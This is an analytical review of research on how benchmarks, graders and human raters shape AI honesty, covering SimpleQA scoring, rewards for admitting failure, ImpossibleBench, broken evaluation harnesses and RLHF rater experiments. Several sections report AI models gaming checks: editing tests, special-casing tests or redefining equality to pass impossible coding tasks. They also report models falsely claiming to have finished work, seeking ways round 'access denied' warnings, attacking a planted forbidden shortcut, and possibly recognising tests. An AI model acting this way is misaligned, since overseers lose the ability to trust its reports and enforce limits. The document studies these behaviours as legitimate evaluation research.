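This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when the threshold is 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, includes results for two models whose ranking depends on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on about half of the questions. The older model ranks higher by accuracy. But if a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini averages −0.51 and the newer model −0.04.

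A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce invented answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. A developer who cared about accuracy scores would therefore reject the safer method.

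When the question stated the scoring rule, the double-answer method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero needs careful interpretation, though, because there the model picked the better answer when its two answers disagreed, instead of abstaining.

Telling the models about the penalty also helped without the double-answer method. With one point off for each error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 without this information and 0.18 with it. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-answer method, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

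Even if the grader has the right answer to every question, these benchmarks are flawed because their scoring rule treats every question as one the model ought to answer. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules, so their claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist depends on the argument that developers choose designs and training methods that raise benchmark scores.

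### Rewarding models for admitting failure

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes falsely claimed to have taken an action or finished a task. OpenAI changed the reward when training gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It created tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that were too large or needed a network connection the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled a web browser or made it return errors, or removed something essential from the user's request, such as an image.

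OpenAI knew these tasks were infeasible because it had put the obstacles there. In the formula above, planted obstacles raise q. If made-up answers pass 60% of the time elsewhere, honesty earns more reward than invention once there are more than six planted tasks for every ten infeasible tasks that graders fail to recognise. Planting obstacles works only if the model can't tell the planted tasks from the others.

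| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The improvements are large, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. The first three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on the fourth, AbstentionBench, a public collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions. The model may have learned mainly to recognise the kinds of obstacle it met in training, although AbstentionBench may just be harder. None of the four tests measures how often a model gives up on something it could have done.

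OpenAI also looked for deception in a large sample of real conversations, using an automatic monitor that read the models' written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

Later models have improved further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both at their maximum reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. In a third test, the model met a warning or an "access denied" message during a task and should have respected it. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

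These rates don't describe normal use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran the two honesty tests without the standard instructions that discourage it. OpenAI also warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Such a model might also recognise planted obstacles and learn to be honest only about those.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Automatic tests can be impossible to pass without cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created such tests for *ImpossibleBench* by having a language model alter the tests in two existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. LiveCodeBench has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench involves repairs to real software with many files. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 5 where the specification requires 4. In the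 "conflicting" version, the tests require both the correct and the wrong result. A program that follows the specification fails either version, so any program that passes must be cheating.

In the main experiments, the instructions were to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to alter the tests. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the output needed to pass it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

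Small changes to the set-up made a large difference on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

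Under the loosest instructions, the model had to write a program that followed the specification and passed every test, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests was therefore following half of its instructions, and "cheating" may be a harsh word for that. A model given the strict instructions doesn't have this excuse.

The option to hand over the task probably helped because it gave the model a way to finish honestly. The strict instructions already said to stop, but the program running the experiment kept reporting the failed tests and asking for another attempt, up to ten times. With the new option, a model could end the task by submitting a fixed phrase. Part of the improvement may come from ending the task early, since allowing several attempts raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38% across all the models. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

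Zhong and colleagues tested existing models without training any, so their results are evidence that models will exploit a mistaken grader, but not that mistaken graders taught them to do so.

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when instructed not to, according to *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

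A second evaluator can catch some of this cheating by reading the record of what the model did. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

### Blaming the agent for a broken environment

An honest agent can also lose marks because the software around it fails. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs (step-by-step records of what agents did) and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI systems. They found that many low scores were caused by the test, not the agent. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, accepted too narrow a range of answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. A scoring bug in another, HCAST, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance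 by 16%. Adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. Graders also counted refusals as failures, so a model's refusal to do a task could be mistaken for inability.

In some of the reviewed evaluations, tool errors accounted for half or more of failed tasks. The share of failures unfairly blamed on the agent is smaller, because an agent can cause a tool error itself by sending a badly formed request.

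Kirgis and colleagues also examined a simulated airline help desk, where one measure of reliability counts only tasks that the agent completes in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made this measure understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%.

The program that connects a model to its tools can matter just as much. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven benchmarks through one common program and compared the results with the original scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a database task rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, largely because the original program had often failed to parse its commands. On a retail task, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. Under the common program, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. Those are old models, but the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 also lost 35.5 points on a retail task. These changes show that a large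 part of a score can depend on something other than the model, though they don't show which score is right.

Web tasks add another difficulty, since pages disappear and search results change. An agent can then fail because it cannot get the evidence it needs. Zhu and colleagues provide saved copies of the pages so that every agent has the same evidence.

If a model is trained on such scores, faults that occur completely at random add noise without favouring any approach. A fault in one tool, however, lowers the score of every approach that uses it, so the model learns to avoid the tool and may keep avoiding it after it is repaired.

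### Telling the grader what the agent was allowed to do

An obvious remedy is to give graders more information about the agent's situation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although it concerns permissions, not tools. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Sometimes the agent's correct response was to refuse, for example when a customer asked to cancel a reservation and the airline's policy didn't allow it.

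Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the records. These conversations could end politely, with a satisfied customer. A model judge passed 10 or 11 of them, with or without the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

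The extra information didn't improve the weaker judge, and it made the stronger one too strict. Eleven cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that giving a judge the rules isn't enough, and that anyone who does so should also check how much good work the judge rejects.

A simple rule that didn't use a language model did better, catching all of the same 11 cases. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. However, the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a real help desk wouldn't have one.

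Im also tried automatic checks that could block a change before the agent made it. They didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, and they blocked some valid ones. In the cases Im traced, the agent had good grounds for acting, but the summary sent to the checks left out facts such as the status of the order and whether the customer had proved their identity.

No study appears to have given some graders a list of the agent's working tools, withheld it from others, and compared their scores.

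### What is known about human raters

Almost all the evidence so far is about automatic graders. The coding benchmarks use test programs, and the other studies rely mainly on fixed scoring rules or model judges. Researchers use human judgments mostly to check the model judges.

People also seem to miss made-up claims. OpenAI had people check an automatic grader of factual claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more of the errors. Long tasks are also hard for people to verify. People recorded 850 demonstrations of computer tasks for Lù and colleagues' benchmark, but the researchers had to exclude 327 from its examples of success because reviewers' doubts remained unresolved.

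These results concern the checking half of the incentive example. On the other half, the driving experiment found that people's beliefs about an agent's skill can affect their preferences, but none of these studies asked people to grade an honest "I can't" while they believed the task was possible. Human raters may be more forgiving than a test program, because an explanation such as "the attachment is missing" could change their minds. But they may also doubt the explanation, or prefer the answer that looks finished.

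### Graders who expect too little

Low expectations can also distort training. Suppose a grader thinks a chatbot can't run code and asks it to analyse a spreadsheet. The grader gives a rough estimate 0.9, because that seems to be the best the chatbot could do. A full calculation scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it goes wrong one time in five, it averages 0.8, so training will favour the estimate. A grader who knew that the chatbot could run code might give the estimate 0.5, and training would then favour the calculation. By the same logic, an agent could get higher scores by appearing less able than it is.

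A grader who thinks a task is impossible may do more damage, by mistaking a real solution for a fabricated one. The chatbot would then score 1 for giving up and 0 for succeeding. This could happen with tasks at the edge of a model's ability. In one test, OpenAI gave models unusually difficult, possibly impossible, hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and in 1.3% of runs it solved the assigned problem legitimately. A grader who was certain the exercises had no solution would have marked those successes as cheating.

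Rewards for admitting failure therefore have to depend on whether the task is infeasible. If an admission always earned 0.7, a model would do best to give up whenever its chance of success was below 70%. If it always earned 1, the model would have no reason to try anything.

Automatic tests can be too easy to pass even when no one underestimates the model. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers of the software in SWE-bench would reject about half of the repairs that pass its tests. A model trained only to pass those tests gets no reward for making its repairs good enough to use.

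## Teaching raters the comparison: three experiments in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues dealt with the gap between raters and algorithms by changing the algorithm's preference model to match what people do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead picked a preference model and then tried to get people to follow it.

One reason to do this is convenience, since most existing methods are built on partial return. Another is that people differ, so any single formula will fit some of them badly.

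The researchers ran three more experiments with the delivery game, in which a van loses points as it moves and earns 50 for reaching its destination. One experiment showed raters the relevant numbers, another taught them to work the numbers out, and the third changed only the question they were asked. Each experiment had a control group, a group steered towards partial return, and a group steered towards regret.

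All raters learned the game's point values before they began rating, so the researchers could compare the labels with the correct figures. The table gives the share of labels that agree with each of two rules: always prefer the segment with the higher partial return, or always prefer the one with the lower regret.

| What the researchers did | Intended rule | Match in the control group | Match in the steered group |
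|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the calculation | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Taught the calculation | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the calculation, then switched games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Taught the calculation, then switched games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
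| Changed the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control groups always matched regret better than partial return, which agrees with the original delivery-game study. This left less room to move people towards regret.

### Showing the numbers

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of segments and answered "Which shows better behavior?" The regret group saw the best score possible from the van's starting square, the best score still possible after its moves, and the difference between them, which the researchers called the "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use these figures.

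The participants evidently used the numbers, since both groups' labels fitted the intended model better than the control group's (p < 0.01). The researchers also learned reward functions from sets of labels of various sizes, as in the original study. Labels from people who had seen the numbers generally led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. With partial return, this advantage disappeared only for the largest sets.

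The size of the improvement is uncertain because the groups labelled different pairs. A second round of labelling added pairs in which one van finishes early, by reaching the destination or hitting a sheep. These pairs, most of which are probably easy to judge, made up 46% of the partial-return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's.

The control data also closely resembles the data from the original study. Both came from 50 people over two rounds, with 375 labels in the second round. If the researchers reused the old data, they didn't randomly assign people to the control group, although the paper says they did.

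Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment as a proof of concept, since nobody could use the method in practice. Computing the figures on the screen requires the true reward function, which the labels are supposed to reveal. Anyone who already had that function could train the agent without raters.

Still, the regret group was shown the best the agent could have done, information that raters often lack. A rater who wrongly thought the parcel robot's bridge was open would have learned from such a display that 12 minutes was the best possible time. But the people in this experiment had passed a quiz on the rules, so they mainly needed help finding the best route. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the display contradicts something a rater firmly believes.

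About a quarter of the labels still went against the numbers on screen. The robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a stronger case. Five volunteers compared animated robot movements, each with its total reward shown above it as a reference for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the movement with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. People in the delivery game had learned to treat points as the goal, which may be why the numbers influenced them more.

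### Teaching the calculation

The second experiment used a method that an employer of raters could adopt in practice. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, until each of the three groups had ten who passed the checks. Every group labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person, so comparing them is cleaner than in the first experiment.

The training called partial return the "score so far". The regret group also learned to estimate the "biggest possible score increase" from the van's final square, and to add it to the score so far to get the "biggest possible final score". People practised on other maps. They labelled six pairs without guidance, learned the rule from a worked example, and labelled six more with feedback. The researchers then warned them what to ignore, and they labelled a final six practice pairs. The partial-return group, for example,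 was not to choose a van because it looked likely to score more later.

Labels in both groups moved towards the intended model (p < 0.01). But the researchers also changed the question on the real map. They asked one group which path had the highest "score so far" and the other which had the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group chose the path it preferred. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the practice from the effect of telling people what to measure. The statistical tests also treat nearly 500 labels per group as independent, although they came from only ten people, so the p-values are probably too small.

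The regret group didn't learn the whole regret calculation either. Both segments in a pair started from the same square, so the researchers left the best possible score from that square out of the training. People therefore learned to look ahead, but not to compare the van's performance with the best it could have done from its starting square. People in the original study had given that part of the calculation only half the expected weight. Nobody has shown that training can fix this, though choosing pairs with the same start avoids the need to.

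Learning to look ahead may have helped people understand the game. The researchers excluded one of 11 people from the regret group for failing the checks, compared with nine of 19 from each of the other groups. These uneven exclusions probably didn't exaggerate the benefit of regret training, since the control group lost more of its weaker members.

Rewards learned from the regret group's labels led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's. The partial-return group's labels led to poor driving, even though they fitted the partial-return model much better than before.

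The main reason seems to be that partial return needs pairs in which one van finishes early, a weakness Knox and colleagues had already found in this game. The researchers deliberately chose such pairs in the first experiment, but in the second they mostly used random moves, and few vans finished early. The learned driving improved when they added 50 artificial pairs in which only one van reached the destination, with labels that followed partial return exactly.

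An algorithm that assumed partial return learned good driving from the regret group's labels, even though they broke its assumption, and worse driving from labels that conformed to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had learned the advantage from the regret group's labels and was using it as a reward, which can work well.

### A new game

Raters in a real project can't practise on the task itself with feedback, because that requires knowing the right answers. The researchers therefore tested whether training in one game would transfer to another. They taught three new groups of ten in the delivery game, then introduced a space game with different graphics and point values. A spaceship had to reach Earth, losing 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for a move through an asteroid field.

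The partial-return training carried over to the raters' labels, which matched the rule 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the control group. The regret training had no detectable effect, with both groups at about 73%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant "very difficult", the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The regret group also rated its own skill at the calculation lower, 4.6 compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05), and neither had appeared when people rated the game they had trained on.

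This is some evidence of extra strain, but a score of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end, so tiredness may not be the main cause. Working out the highest possible final score means finding the best route across an unfamiliar map, while working out the score so far only requires adding up what the ship has already done. Even an alert rater who knows the rule for regret can be wrong about where the ship could go next. Unwillingness is an unlikely explanation, since people agreed with the regret rule more than with the partial-return rule (6.6 compared with 4.8 out of 7).

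The researchers also found that the regret group's labels produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's, and they count this as a success for the training. That conclusion is hard to accept because the labels followed regret no more closely than before. The researchers judged the improvement from graphs, without a significance test, and with ten people per group it could easily be chance.

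They suggest that future work teach regret as a quick intuition, since people lean towards it without any training. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

### Changing only the question

The third experiment tested rewording the question, which takes much less work than training people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage regret. The researchers could find only nine people for the regret group who passed the checks, so each group had nine.

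The question about immediate outcomes moved labels about half as far towards partial return as the training had (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making did not change the labels significantly. Both questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question did, though for regret this again happened without a clear change in the labels.

The question might matter more when luck is involved, because a good decision can turn out badly. To test this, the researchers added tunnels to the game. A van that enters one comes out of another at random. Suppose driving on is worth 41 points, and a tunnel leads with equal chance to a square worth 48 or one worth 38. Entering is the right decision because the tunnel is worth 43 on average, so it has zero regret wherever the van comes out. A rater who judges by results would score the move +5 or −5, the difference between the square's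 value and that average. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this measure the *change in expected return*. When outcomes aren't random, it equals regret with the sign reversed.

Ten people per group compared segments in this version. One group answered the decision-making question, and another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was supposed to make people judge by results. Neither question significantly shifted labels towards its intended model. The share of labels that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when people answered the decision-making question. The "start with" question significantly improved the fit to regret instead.

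That unexpected result could be due to chance, since the researchers ran many comparisons. They had chosen the wordings for the main question experiment by voting among themselves, and the results suggest that experts can't reliably predict how raters will take a question. Anyone using wording to steer raters should test it on a small group first.

### When a better fit is a better label

A label that fits the algorithm's preference model isn't necessarily a good one. If an employer told raters to always choose the clip on the left, a model that predicted "left" would be right every time but learn nothing about driving. In a milder example, the algorithm learned to drive poorly from the partial-return group's labels.

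Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also judged labels by the driving learned from them, which is a more useful test. But they could do this only because they had written the game's reward function. An employer who collects ratings of a household robot has no such function to check the results against.

Raters may also disagree with the labels they give. After the same-game experiment, people who had learned the partial-return rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, while the regret group gave its rule 6.3. The researchers defend the training by arguing that it changes only how people turn their values into labels, not the values themselves. An algorithm that knows the rule can then work backwards from the labels to the values. This is reasonable as long as raters follow the rule and the rule preserves the information the algorithm needs, which partial return often doesn't.

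The choice of rule also determines how much damage a false belief can do. In the parcel example, a rater who judges by regret and thinks the closed bridge is open prefers an unfinished clip of the robot heading for the bridge to one of the robot on the longer road. Training in regret wouldn't correct this, because it teaches people how to use their beliefs about the alternatives but doesn't make those beliefs more accurate. Under partial return, two such clips of three minutes each both score −3, whatever the rater believes about the bridge.

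So partial return is attractive to an employer whose raters know little about the agent's options. But the clips then have to show the consequences of the agent's actions, because raters no longer infer them.

The choice matters less for most chatbot training, which treats each answer as a complete task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for language models that carry out long tasks. But a rater has no obvious way to add up the "score so far" of a half-finished research project, and the researchers doubt that partial return would be easy to explain for language model outputs.

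In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for a different standard, under which a label counts as a preference only if the rater would give it again later and under an equivalent wording. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In two datasets of ratings of AI behaviour, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

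A new question changed people's labels in the delivery game, but this needn't be worrying by this standard, because "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" aren't equivalent wordings. Someone can sensibly think that one van scored more points and the other made better choices.

Consistency checks also miss mistakes that a rater makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test. A rater who always believes that a broken search tool works would pass too.

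If small changes to the interface affect the labels, anyone who uses the data later needs to know what the raters saw. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat preference collection as a kind of survey and conclude that companies disclose too little about how they do it.

### Raters who know they are training an AI

People may also change their answers without prompting from the designer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people behaved differently once they knew an AI would learn from them.

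Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the second player rejects the offer. Participants played 24 rounds as the second player. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01).

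This could have been self-interest, since a fairer AI would pay them more later. So in a second experiment, 107 people learned that only other participants would later face the AI. They rejected low offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and more often than a control group.

Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down a $3 offer meant losing at most 15 cents. The training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning. The control group didn't, so some of the effect may have come from feeling watched.

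The change in behaviour can persist after people stop training an AI. The same researchers ran five such experiments for *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and invited participants back. Kool told Government Technology that those who returned two or three days later played as they had before, even though they knew they were no longer training anything.

It isn't clear that people were trying to teach the AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggested that the set-up may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) later supported this. Treiman and colleagues designed a version in which accepting unfair offers would have earned people more both immediately and later, but people training the AI still rejected them, which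 looks more like intuition than strategy.

The participants were players in a bargaining game, so applying the results to paid raters is an inference, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues overstate them slightly by calling them findings about annotators. But raters do know that their labels are used for training. A rater who thinks a chatbot is too cautious might mark down a sensible refusal to make it less cautious. The label would then reflect what the rater wants the chatbot to become and a guess about how training works. An algorithm that treated the label as a judgment of that one answer would interpret it incorrectly.

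Knowing more about the training seems to change how people play. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman and colleagues let participants choose whether to read about how their data would be used. Most agreed to train the AI without reading this information, and they played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who did read it rejected more unfair offers, though they may have cared more about fairness to begin with, since they chose to read it. Even so, a company that tests a new briefing for its raters should give the comparison group the same information about training. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of knowing about the training for the effect of the briefing.

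## Showing raters other options and later outcomes

Outside a game with known rewards, employers usually can't show raters the regret of an AI's choices. But they can often show some of what raters would otherwise have to imagine, such as another answer to the same question, another path through the same room, or what happened after a user took a chatbot's advice.

### Why a second option changes judgments

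Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average salaries students offered to two job candidates, one with more experience and one with better grades. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. The order reversed among students who saw only one candidate, who offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. The preference among students who saw both was weak (p = 0.1),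 but the change between the two ways of judging was clear (p < 0.001).

Hsee argues that the students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. They rated how clear an idea they had of each on a scale from 1 to 4, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Someone who sees only one candidate therefore judges by the grades. Seeing a second candidate makes the number of programs meaningful, because 70 is plainly a lot more than 10.

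If seeing a second option helps raters by giving them information, telling them that information in a sentence should help too. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had little sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had more. Half the students learned only that less distortion is better. The other half also learned the best and worst distortion figures on the market.

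| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Would pay for 5 discs, better sound | Would pay for 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| The range on the market | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| The range on the market | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when students knew the range. Those who saw only one player then valued it much as they would have if they had seen both.

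Ratings also depend on the kind of information raters have. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on one score from an unfamiliar exam. Without further information, students rated a score of 1,100 at 5.13 and a score of 1,400 at 5.84. When they knew that these were the worst and best scores, the ratings were 3.04 and 8.30. Students who knew only that the average score was 1,250 sorted applicants into good and bad but hardly distinguished 1,300 (6.40) from 1,400 (6.84).

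The parcel robot's 12-minute trip is hard to judge on its own, but a rater who knew the range of possible times could judge it without watching any other trips.

### Hiring with one candidate or two

Hsee's experiments don't establish that side-by-side judgments are more accurate, because nobody can say which programmer was worth more. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, ran an experiment with a right answer.

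Some participants did two rounds of a task, either adding numbers or finding words in a grid. Another 554 people then played employers. Some employers saw one candidate, and others saw a man and a woman together. They were shown each candidate's gender and first-round score, which was 9 or 10, and knew that the average was 10. They could choose a candidate they had seen or take one at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for each correct answer their candidate gave in the second round.

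First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender didn't. Many employers used it anyway. These are the shares who chose each candidate for the arithmetic task:

| | Man who scored 9 | Woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate shown | 65% | 44% |
| Both candidates shown | 3% | 57% |

Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, so random picking would have selected each candidate 33% of the time instead of 50%. That explains only a small part of why the share of employers choosing the man fell from 65% to 3%, and it can't explain why the share choosing the woman rose. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw only a below-average candidate chose that candidate, compared with about 8% of those who also saw a better one.

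Like a rater who is wrong about an AI's capabilities, the employers held a false belief about what the candidates would be able to do. Bohnet and colleagues checked this with another 110 employers, who each saw a single candidate's second-round score, which determined the employer's pay. These employers chose women about as often as men, so the original employers probably didn't dislike hiring women for arithmetic but expected them to do worse. Seeing two candidates reduced the influence of that belief, although nobody had told the employers it was wrong.

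However, the two candidates in a pair always had different scores, so an employer could simply choose the one with the higher score. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the scores are equal. Most AI behaviour comes without a score, so a rater comparing two clips or answers may still rely on beliefs about the agent.

### Extra answers and reference answers

Chatbot raters often already see two answers at once. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether seeing two answers changes raters' judgments. They collected ratings of single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, as well as direct comparisons of the same answers in pairs. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the ratings implied a different verdict from the direct comparison.

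Part of that disagreement is noise. When four people compared the same pair, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called it a tie. The answers with conflicting verdicts also tended to be close in quality. But Bansal and colleagues also found a pattern. People gave higher ratings to answers packed with information, but preferred the more accurate answer in a direct comparison. Hsee's explanation would fit this pattern, since a wrong date looks fine by itself, but when a second answer gives a different date, the rater knows that at least one of them is wrong.

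It's harder to tell whether ratings or comparisons train a better chatbot, because the answer depends on how people evaluate it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the picks side by side, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate over plain Alpaca by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated single answers, the comparison-trained model gained 4 points and the rating-trained model 5.

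Comparisons can also distinguish between answers that get the same rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs in which both had the same helpfulness score. The preferences may reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, or trivial ones that people notice only because they see the answers side by side.

A *reference answer* shows the rater what a good response looks like. There is little evidence that it helps human raters. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, gave human-written answers to model judges but deliberately kept them from the people whose opinions it used to check those judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored answers from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric and an example of an answer worth 5. Two raters gave the same score only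 52.2% of the time. They agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best, even though the example showed them the top of the scale. The study had no group without the example, so the example may still have helped.

Reference outputs can be a poor standard for judging models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people scored the outputs of four models along with the reference outputs, and the references got the lowest scores for quality.

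No study appears to have given some human raters a reference answer or extra candidate answers, withheld them from others, and compared the chatbots trained on each group's labels. Hsee's exam-score results suggest trying a design that shows raters both a weak and a strong example. The two together would give raters a range, whereas a single reference may only help them sort answers into better and worse.

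### CHOP: four paths through the same scene

Robots that navigate by camera often learn by imitating paths that a person drove by remote control. These paths may include slow reactions or poor decisions, which the robot learns to copy. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the recorded paths with alternatives that the robot could have taken in the same scene.

For each of 187,920 scenes, the researchers drew four candidate paths on the view from the robot's camera. One was the recorded path, and two were the same path rotated to the left or right. For the fourth, an annotator said whether the robot should have kept further to one side, and the program drew a path that way. Pairing the four paths gave six comparisons per scene, or 1,127,520 in total. Two of the eight annotators worked on each scene, and they agreed 79.3% of the time.

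The researchers then trained three versions of each of three navigation models (GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA). The first version imitated the recorded path, and the second imitated the path that had won the most comparisons in each scene. The third learned a reward function from all the comparisons and adjusted its behaviour to earn more of that reward.

| | Recorded path | Winning path | Reward from all comparisons |
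|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions, GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| Near-collisions, ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |
| Near-collisions, OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | 845 |
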